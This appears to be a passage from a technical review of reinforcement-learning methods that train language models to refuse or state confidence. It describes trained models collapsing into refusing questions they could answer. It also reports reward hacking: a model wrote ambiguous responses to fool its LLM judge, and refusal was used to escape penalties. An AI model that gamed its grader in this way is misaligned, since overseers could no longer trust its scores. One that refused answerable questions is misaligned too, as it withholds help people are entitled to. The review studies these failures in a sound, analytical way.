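If a model is rewarded for refusing when its measured confidence is low, it may earn more by appearing to know less than it does. An and Xu observed similar behavior when they removed the reward for correct answers from FiSCoRe and the model marked almost everything "unsure". Scattered wrong answers form small groups, so the model earned the full confidence reward each time it marked them "unsure". The experiment does not show that the model hid answers it knew.

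*KARL* reports a different trick. When a language model judged whether each response was right, wrong or a refusal, the model being trained began to write ambiguous responses. The judge could mark these as correct if they contained the answer and as uncertain if they didn't, so they escaped the penalty for errors. *KARL* therefore detects refusals first, by matching set phrases, and sends only the remaining responses to the judge.

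KARL's reward has a further weakness, at least in theory. If all eight samples are refusals, the group has no right answer, so each refusal earns 1, as much as a right answer would. A model that refused everything would therefore get the maximum reward. Refusals can also make a question look unknown, because they leave fewer attempts at an answer. A model that is right on a quarter of its attempts will fail all eight 10% of the time. If six of the eight samples are refusals, it will fail both remaining attempts 56% of the time, in which case each refusal earns 1. However, KARL's reported runs with groups of eight did not end in constant refusal, even without the first stage. REIN has some protection because, leaving aside the rewards for format and self-checking, it gives a right answer three times the reward of a justified refusal.

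*BAPO* (2026) trains search agents with a similar rule. It reports reward hacking and responds by sometimes switching off the refusal reward, based on the share of refusals early in training and on how varied the samples are later. AWA-RL measures success rates before this training, so the model can't lower them by refusing, but they become outdated as training proceeds. TIAR excludes refusals from its estimated success rate, so refusing more often doesn't directly make a question look harder. However, it leaves fewer attempts to count, and with only two attempts the estimate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

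## Why training can end in constant refusal or ignore the threshold

Reinforcement learning can train the wrong behaviour even when the reward makes the right one optimal, because it changes a model in small steps and can stall far from the optimum. Under fixed payoffs, the best policy is to answer when the model's chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. Yet *KARL* reports runs that ended in constant refusal, and Wu and colleagues trained a model that ignored the threshold in its prompt.

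Constant refusal is sometimes correct. With L = 10, a model that is never more than 91% sure of any answer should refuse every question. Training has gone wrong when the model refuses questions it could reliably answer correctly.

### How refusal becomes hard to undo

Let a be the probability that the model attempts a question, and p its chance of being right if it does. The model computes a from an internal score v, which can be any number:

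a = 1/(1 + e^(−v))

The average reward is a × [p − L(1 − p)]. Training changes v in proportion to the slope of that reward, which is

a(1 − a) × [p − L(1 − p)]

The part in square brackets always has the right sign, since it is positive when p is above the threshold and negative when p is below it. But a(1 − a) is close to zero when a is close to zero. A model that almost never answers a question produces almost no answers for training to reinforce.

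The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, called the KL penalty, should pull a model that refuses too much back towards answering. However, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that this pull contains the same vanishing factor:

β × a(1 − a) × (v₀ − v)

Here v₀ is the starting model's score and β is the strength of the penalty. The table shows both forces for a question the model gets right 90% of the time, with L = 1, β = 0.01 and a starting model that attempts 88% of questions.

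| Chance of answering | Push from the reward | Pull from the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.008 | 0.0007 |
| 0.01% | 0.00008 | 0.00001 |

Both forces favour answering this question, but training on other questions can still teach the model to refuse it. Suppose 80 of 100 training questions have a 20% chance of a right answer and the other 20 have a 90% chance. With L = 1, the average reward per attempt is −0.6 on the hard questions and 0.8 on the easy ones. If the model attempts all of them equally often, the overall average is −0.32, so training lowers its general tendency to answer, including on the easy questions. The best policy would answer only the 20 easy questions, but by the time the model has learned to tell the two kinds apart, a(1 − a) may be too small for it to recover.

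The KL penalty is also too small to prevent this. Refusing everything adds a penalty of β × ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02, but avoids the starting model's loss of 0.28 per question. Computing the divergence in the opposite direction, from the starting model to the current one, would give a slope that doesn't vanish. An entropy bonus, a common reward for varied output, wouldn't help because its slope also vanishes.

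The proof needs three main conditions:

1. Answering every question loses reward on average.
2. The questions share the parameters that decide whether to answer, and the confidence signal feeding that decision stays within a fixed range.
3. Refusing is an action that the model chooses during training.

If any one of these is missing, the collapse doesn't occur in the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse. For example, if every question had its own separate score v, a weak KL penalty would let each score settle on the correct side of the threshold. Their theory treats training as a smooth average process, and its extension to whole texts assumes separate parameters for the content of answers and refusals. Ordinary language models share those parameters, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

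A developer could easily miss the collapse into constant refusal. The average reward starts below zero and rises towards zero, roughly in proportion to −1/time, so the training curve looks like steady improvement while the model stops answering. The model can recover, but this can take an extremely long time.

### Collapse in language models

The theorem doesn't cover ordinary language models, so the experiments matter more. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, chosen so that always answering would lose reward. They restricted the model's first token to two options, one for answering and one for refusing, so they could read its exact probability of answering. They trained it with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each sample's reward with the mean reward of the other samples and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

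They then tested the model on 500 new questions of the easy kind. Within ten training steps, the median chance of answering fell from 100% to below 1%, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.002%. The model could still answer correctly when forced to respond, and was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout. All three runs gave this result.

A control run showed that the reward signal from the hard questions caused the collapse. The run removed that signal but kept everything else the same, including the KL penalty on the hard questions, and the median chance of answering the easy questions stayed at 100%. At the end of the collapsed run, the reward gradient on a fixed set of questions was zero and the KL gradient was almost zero, while the reward gradient in the control was 108.

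A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, although it had started by answering only about half of the questions it knew. Its median chance of answering stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps, then recovered to 100% by step 7,900. The average recovered only to 65%, so the model still refused many questions. Few developers would wait that long, since language-model runs in this literature often stop after about a thousand steps.

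These experiments show that the collapse can happen in a real language model, but not how common it is. The training mixture was designed to meet the first condition, and both models came from the same family. The tests also did not cover refusals that a model phrases freely after some reasoning.

TruthRL, which uses L = 1, did not collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that curated or retrieval-based training data may not meet the first condition. That may be true of the runs with retrieval, but without retrieval, the untrained Llama's answers on CRAG were wrong slightly more often than right. If the training questions were similar to those in CRAG, a small average loss from answering was not enough to cause a collapse.

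### Why group normalisation removes the penalty

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation has a surprising effect when only two reward values occur in a group. Let a share s of the samples earn the higher reward h and the rest earn the lower reward l. Then

mean = s × h + (1 − s) × l

standard deviation = (h − l) × √(s(1 − s))

The higher reward is (1 − s)(h − l) above the mean, and the lower one is s(h − l) below it. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels h − l:

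advantage of the higher reward = √((1 − s)/s)

advantage of the lower reward = −√(s/(1 − s))

Only the shares remain. A wrong answer among seven refusals gets the same advantage whether the penalty is 1 or 9.

| Group of eight samples | Penalty L | Right | Wrong | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wrong, 7 refusals | 1 or 9 | – | −2.65 | 0.38 |
| 1 right, 7 refusals | 1 or 9 | 2.65 | – | −0.38 |
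| 1 right, 1 wrong, 6 refusals | 1 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 right, 1 wrong, 6 refusals | 9 | 0.66 | −2.63 | 0.33 |

The size of the penalty matters only when right answers, wrong answers and refusals all appear in the same group. Once the model refuses most of the time, nearly every group that contains an answer contains just one. In a group of G samples, that answer gets +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, so its average advantage is

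(2p − 1) × √(G − 1)

This is positive when p is above one half. Che and colleagues describe the result as an effective penalty of 1, whatever penalty the developer chose. With L = 4.5, the model should answer only above 82%, but in this situation GRPO also encourages it to answer at 60%. If it then answers more often, mixed groups become common again and the full penalty discourages answering. In theory, the model settles at roughly one answer per group on such questions, so how often it answers depends on the group size.

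This was checked by training only a small decision layer on top of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using answers graded in advance. When answers were rare, the training signal was the same for penalties of 1, 4 and 9. Some developers discard groups in which all rewards are equal and sample new ones. This makes each update more informative but requires more samples, so the average effect of the reward per sample doesn't change.

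With L = 1, as in TruthRL, the effective penalty equals the intended one, so this distortion does no harm.

### Making a model follow a threshold in its prompt

Wu and colleagues wanted one model to serve users with different tolerances for error. For each training question, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 and stated it in the prompt, along with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems with GRPO. On AIME 2024, the model's refusal and error rates barely changed with the threshold, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of learning a coherent strategy from so many thresholds at once.

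He, He and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler explanation in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, and it follows from the derivation above. For every t above 0, a right answer earns more than a refusal, and a refusal earns more than a wrong answer. Only the size of the penalty distinguishes t = 0.1 from t = 0.9, and normalisation removes that difference from every group with only two reward values. When they reproduced the training, groups with all three outcomes were rare and became rarer. A model that learns one level of caution for all thresholds will also refuse too much at t = 0.

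The RLEC method subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, questions with high thresholds could dominate training, because the penalty is 9 at t = 0.9 and 99 at t = 0.99. RLEC therefore multiplies all three payoffs by (1 − t)^b, which leaves the decision to answer or refuse unchanged because it scales them equally.

| Threshold t | b = 0: right / wrong | b = 1: right / wrong |
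|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 / −0.11 | 0.9 / −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 / −1 | 0.5 / −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 / −9 | 0.1 / −0.9 |

Training starts at b = 0, where the differences between thresholds are large, and moves steadily to b = 1, where updates are more stable.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 15,000 maths problems and 15,000 HotpotQA questions, with thresholds up to 0.9. Across eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased refusals from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on answered questions from about 68% to 81%. With Wu and colleagues' method, both barely changed. On AIME problems, RLEC's behaviour changed gradually as the threshold moved in steps of 0.01, and the trend continued to 0.95, beyond the training range.

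Restoring the division by the standard deviation in RLEC made the refusal curves for different thresholds overlap again. This is good evidence that normalisation caused the original failure, and it counts against Mohamadi and colleagues' suggestion that a single model lacks the capacity to handle all penalties. But removing the division isn't enough. With b fixed at 1, the curves also nearly overlapped, and with b fixed at 0, the refusal rate fluctuated sharply.

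The model follows the threshold only loosely, reaching 81% accuracy when asked for 90%. The shortfall is largest on obscure facts. On a version of SimpleQA, where the model gets fewer than 5% of questions right when forced to answer, its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer fell short of the threshold by an average of 38 percentage points.

### Overconfidence from the same division

The normalisation problem also arises when models state their confidence instead of refusing. Bereket and Leskovec trained models to predict the probability of yes-or-no outcomes, with a logarithmic score as the reward. In a simulation with 20 kinds of question, each with its own true rate, GRPO pushed predictions to 1% or 99%, depending on which outcome was more likely. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation cut the calibration error from 0.239 to 0.002. When Qwen3-4B predicted the effects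 of reducing gene activity in cells, the same change cut the error from 0.292 to 0.036 and raised AUROC from 0.69 to 0.72. PPO and RLOO, which don't use this division, were also well calibrated.

Suppose an outcome has a 70% chance of happening, and half the samples in a group report 70% while the other half report 90%. Under the Brier score, the 90% reports do better by 0.08 if the outcome happens and worse by 0.32 if it doesn't. Their average advantage is 0.7 × 0.08 − 0.3 × 0.32 = −0.04, so an unnormalised reward favours the accurate report. After normalisation, the two-value formula gives the better half +1 and the worse half −1, whether or not the outcome happens. The 90% reports then average 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so training favours overconfidence.

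The same pattern holds less strictly in groups with more varied reports. When most reports are high, an unexpected "no" spreads the rewards widely, and dividing by that large spread shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for the Brier score, though they trained models only with the logarithmic score.

In their experiments, every sample in a group faces the same outcome. When a model answers a question, some of its samples can be right and others wrong, so the result applies most directly when all the samples agree. A developer who trains confidence reports with GRPO therefore has good reason to omit the division, although He and colleagues cite other studies in which it made training more stable or efficient.

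### Normalising refusals separately

In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) keep the normalisation but exclude refusals from it. They first tested fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and between 0.2 and 0.8 for a refusal. On maths problems, Qwen3-8B almost never refused, whereas Llama-3.1-8B refused everything during training when the reward for refusing was 0.5 or more.

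The paper attributes both results to a bias in the advantages. But under its condition, training discourages refusal when the share of right answers among attempts exceeds the refusal payoff, which is exactly the threshold the payoffs are supposed to set. Qwen got about 75% of the test problems right before training, so the payoffs favored answering most of them. Llama averaged only 19%, so the payoffs favored refusing most of them. Llama still should not have refused everything, because it could solve some of the problems.

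UCPO calculates the advantages of right and wrong answers among themselves, then sets

advantage of a refusal = γ × advantage of a right answer

The factor γ depends on the shares of right answers R, wrong answers W and refusals U in the group:

γ = [W/(U + W)] × (1 − U) − [R/(R + W)] × U

γ is high when the model makes many errors and rarely refuses, and becomes negative when the model refuses often despite usually being right. With 2 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 4 refusals, γ is 0.49. A right answer then gets an advantage of 2.24, a wrong one −0.45 and a refusal 1.10. UCPO skips groups that lack either right or wrong answers, so a group containing only refusals can't reinforce refusing.

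On five maths tests, Llama trained with UCPO refused 39% of problems and was right on 28% of those it answered, compared with 20% after ordinary GRPO. Without the γ adjustment, refusals reached about 80%. UCPO therefore prevents constant refusal, but it doesn't account for how heavily an error should be penalized. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains, a model that is wrong on most of its answers scores lower than one that always refuses.

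### A logarithmic objective

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, change what training maximises. They start from payoffs of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback such as a refusal, and 0 for an error, which put the threshold at c. They prove that the gradient of the average reward vanishes as any one of the three outcomes approaches certainty. Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

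(1 − c) × ln P(success) + c × ln(1 − P(error))

The slope of ln P(success) is the slope of P(success) divided by P(success). When successes are rare, this division cancels the factor that made the ordinary gradient vanish. In practice, the successes in a group share a total weight of 1 − c, however few there are, and successes and fallbacks together share a weight of c. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average.

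The logarithm also changes the best policy. Suppose a model has a chance p of answering a question correctly and can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones. Setting the slope of the objective to zero gives

best chance of answering = (1 − c)/(1 − p)

for p below c, and 100% above it. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.2, the model should answer a quarter of the time, whereas the original payoffs make refusal better every time. GracefulRL thus keeps the model trying on questions below the threshold, and some of those attempts will be errors. In a group with no success at all, however, only the second term has any effect, and it favours refusing.

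Arora and colleagues trained one Qwen3-4B-Base model on maths with five levels of c, each paired with an instruction in the prompt. The instruction for c = 0.8 was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME problems, errors fell from 79.1% at c = 0 to 8.9% at c = 0.8, while successes fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

This is a large improvement for most users, but not for those who penalize errors most heavily. The model solved at most 20.9% of problems at c = 0, and therefore at most 17.8% at c = 0.8. At c = 0.8, it was right on no more than two thirds of the problems it answered, below the 80% that this threshold implies. With the corresponding penalty of four points per error, it would have scored higher by refusing everything. With a penalty of one point per error, it would score up to 8.9 points per hundred problems, compared with about −58 at c = 0.

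Ordinary training on the same kind of payoffs often failed. With c = 0.4, RLOO drove the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base to refuse every training problem, while GracefulRL reached 21% success and 58% refusals. In a maze where the agent could go to the goal or to an easily reached safe square, the agent trained with RLOO almost stopped going to the safe square at c = 0.1 and went only there at 0.3 or above. Entropy bonuses didn't help in the maze. Tying the fallback payoff to the model's current success rate was also unreliable, as refusals in the maths runs eventually dropped below 0.5%.

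The Minesweeper runs extend the method to decisions a model can't undo. Hitting a mine counts as an error, clearing the board as a success, and surviving to the last turn without clearing it as a fallback. Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on boards that took 8 turns and tested it on 500 boards that took 12.

| Training | Success | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic objective, c = 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% |
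| GracefulRL, c = 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL, c = 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| RLOO, c = 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With c = 0.5, the model won more games and hit fewer mines than the model trained on success alone. The success-only model made many of its errors late in the game, when only a risky move could still win and surviving earned nothing. Arora and colleagues suggest that the reward for surviving also led the c = 0.5 model to safer positions from which it could still win. The increase in wins may be specific to games like this one, since caution usually led to fewer successes in their other tests.

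GracefulRL can still collapse into constant fallback because its guarantee applies to the average gradient, which training only estimates from a group of samples. If no sample in the group succeeds, the first term has nothing to reinforce. In the maze at c = 0.8, runs with 16 or 32 samples per group ended in constant fallback, while a run with 64 still succeeded some of the time.

### Refusing during training or thresholding afterwards

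RLEC and GracefulRL keep refusal as an action and repair the training signal. Che and colleagues recommend the alternative of having the model answer every question in training, teaching it to report its confidence, and applying the threshold only in use. Every sample then contains an answer that a grader can check, so the model can't escape the signal by refusing. Their reward is

α × c + 1 − (q − c)²

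where c is now 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the reported confidence. With α = 1, this is the RLCR reward plus a constant. An accurate report then earns p² on average, apart from the constant, so improving a hopeless answer brings almost no gain at first. They therefore recommend α above 1, which makes any improvement in accuracy worthwhile.

When the 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with α = 2 on the mixture of questions that had caused the collapse, its coverage rose from 47% to about 80% and its Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage and a Brier score of 0.05. In both cases, a probe on the model's internal state supplied the confidence, so the experiments don't test confidence that the model writes out. They also compare the reports only with the unrepaired refusal reward, not with RLEC or GracefulRL.

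He and colleagues compared RLEC with RLCR. They used a program to withhold RLCR's answers when its stated confidence was below the threshold. The table averages eight benchmarks with equal weight. At threshold t, the payoff is 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal, and it is averaged over thresholds from 0 to 0.9.

| Model and method | Accuracy if it must answer | Average shortfall from the threshold | Average payoff |
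|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RLCR | 46.4% | 0.156 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-4B, RLEC | 46.6% | 0.114 | 0.153 |
| Qwen3-30B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.092 | 0.146 |
| Qwen3-30B, RLEC | 52.4% | 0.083 | 0.188 |

RLCR had the better payoff with the smaller model, and RLEC did with the 30-billion-parameter model. RLEC's lead came from the three knowledge benchmarks, as the two methods were close on maths and science. On the two hardest knowledge benchmarks, both methods had negative payoffs with both models, so refusing every question would have scored higher.

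GracefulRL achieved more successes with fewer errors than RLCR with a threshold across Arora and colleagues' maths tests. GracefulRL's logarithmic objective may itself have improved the model's maths, so this result doesn't settle whether refusal should be an action. RLCR used an ordinary average reward, and its accuracy on AIME peaked early and then declined. The smaller RLCR model also used only three confidence values (0, 0.1 and 0.2), which left very few useful thresholds. Arora and colleagues suggest training confidence reports with a logarithmic objective too, which would make the comparison fairer.

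For questions with a single answer, confidence reports are the safer starting point, especially when most training questions are beyond the model. They prevent training from ending in constant refusal, and a developer can correct the threshold on test questions without retraining. They still need an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and enough distinct confidence values for the threshold to matter. Training refusal directly makes more sense for agents. In a game like Minesweeper, the model has to choose a safe move at every turn, so a program that withholds its final answer would act too late. A developer who trains refusal directly should regularly force the model to answer a set of questions it is known to get right, because the average reward can rise whether the model is learning caution or collapsing.

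## Whether learned refusal carries over to new questions

A developer can train only on questions that have an answer key or some other label, but users will ask different ones. These may come from a new dataset of the same kind, such as trivia from another source, or cover a new subject, such as history after training on maths. Some may have no answer, whereas the model was trained to refuse only questions it couldn't answer correctly. The task may also change, so that the model uses tools or writes long texts instead of short answers. A model that still refuses the right questions after one of these changes may not do so after another.

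A fall in errors on new questions is weak evidence that a skill has carried over. Suppose a model can answer 10 of 100 new questions correctly, and training has made it refuse 80% of questions regardless of whether it can answer them. It gives 2 right answers and 18 wrong ones. Errors have dropped from 90 to 18, but still only 10% of its answers are right, and it refuses 8 of the 10 questions it could answer.

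Calibration error has the same weakness. If the model gives 0% confidence for all 100 answers, its calibration error and Brier score are both 0.10, which looks excellent, but its AUROC is only 0.50. Checking whether a model's confidence still separates its correct answers from its wrong ones requires AUROC, accuracy on the questions it answers, and the over-refusal rate.

### Early claims and new datasets of the same kind

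The claim that refusal is a general skill goes back to *R-Tuning* (2023), which called it a "meta-skill". The method sorts training questions by whether the model already answers them correctly, then trains the model by imitation to express certainty on those it gets right and uncertainty on the rest. The trained models also declined unknown questions from datasets they had not been trained on.

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) proposed two measures that help to test such a claim. Prudence measures how often a model declines questions it can't answer, and over-conservativeness measures how often it declines questions it answered correctly before training. A general reluctance to answer raises both, whereas a model that declines mainly the questions it can't answer has high prudence and low over-conservativeness. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng,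 Sun and colleagues, 2024) built a separate set of "I don't know" examples for each model, since models differ in which questions they can answer. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) summarises both studies as finding that the models were more accurate on the questions they answered but gave fewer right answers overall.

Reinforcement learning has since given similar results when a model is trained on one set of short factual questions and tested on others. Wei and colleagues trained TruthRL only on CRAG. On the other three test sets, Llama trained this way and given retrieved documents answered about 40% of questions correctly and 19% wrongly, and refused 41% (calculated by removing CRAG from the reported four-set averages). Llama trained for correctness got about half of these questions right and half wrong. TruthRL was almost as good at choosing which questions to refuse on these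 sets as on CRAG. On net, about 22% of its refusals there replaced a right answer, compared with 16% on CRAG.

### New subjects after training on HotpotQA

Damani and colleagues gave RLCR, which subtracts a Brier penalty from the correctness reward, a harder test. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, then tested the model on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and maths. Its calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to an average of 0.21 on the other datasets, which was still well below the 0.46 of the correctness-trained model and the 0.40 of the untrained one. Discrimination barely changed, with an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA and an average of 0.68 on the others.

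The results behind the average vary widely. The table's last column gives the Brier score that a model with RLCR's accuracy would get if it always stated that accuracy as its confidence.

| Test | RLCR accuracy | Calibration error: correctness reward | Calibration error: RLCR | AUROC: RLCR | Brier score: RLCR | Brier score: constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
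| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

RLCR clearly beats the constant report only on TriviaQA. The constant report has an unfair advantage because it assumes the model's accuracy on the new dataset is already known, but the comparison shows how much of the remaining error comes from the overall level of confidence.

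The gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy can't exceed its calibration error, so this model's average confidence was at most 46% on SimpleQA and at least 61% on CommonsenseQA. The true averages are probably near those limits, in which case confidence rose by about 15 points from the first test to the second, while accuracy rose by 79. The model was overconfident on SimpleQA's obscure facts and underconfident on CommonsenseQA's easy questions. It seems to have kept a level of confidence that suited HotpotQA, where it was right 62% of the time.

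On CommonsenseQA, the correctness-trained model looks better calibrated than RLCR. Damani and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the model always states 85% to 100% confidence and about 91% of its answers on this test happened to be right. Its AUROC was 0.50, which means its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

One of the comparison methods was a separate classifier, trained with squared error to judge the correctness-trained model's answers. On SimpleQA it had the same AUROC as RLCR, 0.60, but a calibration error of only 0.06. This low error seems to have been an accident rather than a sign that the classifier had adapted better to obscure facts. The classifier apparently gave low confidence to much of what it hadn't seen in training, which was appropriate only on SimpleQA. On GSM8K, where 80% of the answers were right, its calibration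 error was 0.63, which implies an average confidence near 17%.

A developer could correct RLCR's level of confidence by relabelling it, but this requires graded questions from each new subject. Relabelling can help only as far as the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures. With an AUROC of about 0.73, refusing to answer below a confidence threshold would remove many more wrong answers than right ones, but with the 0.55 measured on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, it would do little better than refusing at random.

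Damani and colleagues found the same pattern with two other models. After training on HotpotQA, OLMo-2-7B had an average AUROC of 0.65 on the six unfamiliar datasets, against 0.53 with the correctness reward, and Qwen3-8B had 0.71 against 0.62. They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a fixed reward for refusing, worth half as much as a right answer. When they told it to answer every question and state its confidence, its AUROC on the unfamiliar datasets was 0.59 and its calibration error was 0.35. This test measured only the confidence reports, which the model wasn't trained to give, so it doesn't show how well its refusals carried over.

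### From maths to obscure facts

Training on maths and testing on facts is a bigger jump. After training on maths, RLCR had an average AUROC of 0.60 on five other datasets and 0.52, about chance, on SimpleQA.

The version that began with a warm-up on written uncertainty analyses reached an average AUROC of 0.66, but its accuracy outside maths was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without the warm-up. Damani and colleagues read its responses and found that the model often worked out the right answer, then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line that told it not to insert numbers into non-maths answers brought accuracy back up to 49.8%, but AUROC fell to 0.62, perhaps because the misplaced numbers had been easy mistakes to spot.

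Wu and colleagues got a better result with a similar reward. They tested their maths-trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on SimpleQA without further training. The table includes some commercial models that they only prompted for their confidence. The last column is the share of questions on which a program with a 50% confidence threshold would either show a right answer or withhold a wrong one.

| Model and confidence signal | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Right decisions at 50% |
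|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before this training, stated | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.82 | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, Brier reward, stated | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.46 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, correctness reward, value network | 3.1% | 0.73 | 0.67 | 23.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, stated | 54.5% | 0.56 | 0.45 | 54.7% |
| Grok-4, stated | 49.2% | 0.66 | 0.31 | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning, stated | 30.8% | 0.78 | 0.20 | 65.8% |
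| GPT-5, stated | 43.8% | 0.84 | 0.10 | 72.9% |

The rise in AUROC from 0.56 to 0.70 is good evidence that some of what the model learned carried over. A model can't raise its AUROC just by lowering its confidence on every question, and training only on maths couldn't have taught it which facts it was missing. Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill a model can have without knowing the subject.

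The further claim, that the small model's calibration error matches that of leading models, means much less. The small model was wrong on 94% of the questions, so stating 0% confidence every time would have given it a calibration error of about 0.06 and a Brier score of 0.06. Its actual calibration error was 0.46, which shows that it remained badly overconfident, and its Brier score was 0.34.

The effect on refusal can be worked out from the last column. With a threshold of 50%, the program made the right decision on 54.0% of the questions, whereas refusing every question would have been right 94% of the time. Since the model was right on only 5.8%, the program must still have shown wrong answers to between 40% and 46% of all questions, and at most 11% of the answers it showed were right. Before training, it would have shown wrong answers to at least 80% of the questions. Training therefore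 cut these errors roughly in half, but a user who asked for answers with at least an even chance of being right would have received almost none that met that standard.

Wu and colleagues also report that PPO's value network carried over less well than stated confidence. Its calibration error was higher, but its AUROC was also slightly higher. The value network can seemingly still rank answers, but its scores are no longer on the right scale, so adjusting them with some graded factual questions might fix the problem.

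The commercial models differ as much as the small ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate but had an AUROC of only 0.56, so a threshold would have improved its output very little. GPT-5 was less accurate, but its confidence was far better at separating its correct answers from its wrong ones. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may rank differently. Wu and colleagues tested only the models' outputs, so we can't tell from their figures whether a reward for confidence or refusal produced GPT-5's advantage.

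An accuracy threshold stated in the prompt carries over to familiar kinds of question but fails on obscure facts. RLEC, which He and colleagues trained on maths and HotpotQA, uses such a threshold. The table shows how far the accuracy of its answers fell below the threshold on average, in percentage points.

| Test | Qwen3-4B: correctness reward | Qwen3-4B: RLEC | Qwen3-30B: correctness reward | Qwen3-30B: RLEC |
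|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 3.3 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPQA | 17.5 | 15.7 | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| AA-Omniscience | 29.2 | 25.9 | 26.5 | 20.9 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 38.9 | 38.1 | 37.2 | 36.8 |

On SimpleQA-Verified, RLEC missed the requested accuracy by about as much as ordinary training did. The 4-billion-parameter model's shortfall implies that about 8% of the answers it gave were right, averaged over the thresholds above zero, compared with about 7% after ordinary training. Its average payoff still improved from −0.21 to −0.11, but nearly all of that gain must have come from answering less often, as in the example of the model that refuses 80% of questions at random.

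He and colleagues suggest that errors on obscure facts come from missing knowledge more often than errors on hard maths problems do. The model can solve a fair number of hard maths problems, so it has fewer solvable questions to pick out among obscure facts.

### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

Some questions have no answer that a model could know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kg without stating the dog's weight. The benchmark draws on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 such questions. It covers missing context, false premises, unclear intentions, matters of opinion and unsettled questions. It also includes questions about events after a model's training, which are answerable but unknown to the model.

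Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable maths and science questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary problems. They counted a response as a refusal if it expressed doubt, pointed out the flaw or answered only in part. A small Llama model graded the responses, and its grades matched human labels 88% of the time.

In a test of 20 models, refusal rates on unanswerable questions ranged from nearly perfect for well-known unknowns to nearly zero for medical cases with missing details. Model size made almost no difference, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Over-refusal was generally rare, so the main problem was models answering questions they should have refused.

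Two models given extra training in reasoning refused 24% less on average than the models they came from, including on maths and science. Letting them reason for longer improved accuracy on answerable questions but generally made refusal worse. The models often filled in the missing information themselves. Sometimes their reasoning expressed uncertainty but their final answer was still definite.

This result is only indirect evidence against reinforcement learning with a correctness reward, although it is often used to argue against the method. Both models, s1.1 and a Llama version of DeepSeek-R1, learned by imitating reasoning that another model had written. Kirichenko and colleagues have more direct evidence from Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers published a copy after every stage of training. The last stage, reinforcement learning with a correctness reward, lowered the refusal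 rate on unanswerable questions.

A comparison by Liang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek built its V3 chat model and its R1 reasoning model on the same base. On Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice benchmark, R1 was more accurate than V3 on answerable questions (83.4% against 77.5%) but refused far fewer of the unanswerable ones (9.1% against 31.2%). It also refused fewer answerable questions (0.2% against 4.3%). The two models differ in other parts of their training too, so this is only supporting evidence.

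In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning could cut a model's refusal rate on unanswerable problems by more than 80%. If every training problem has an answer, the model never sees a case where it should refuse.

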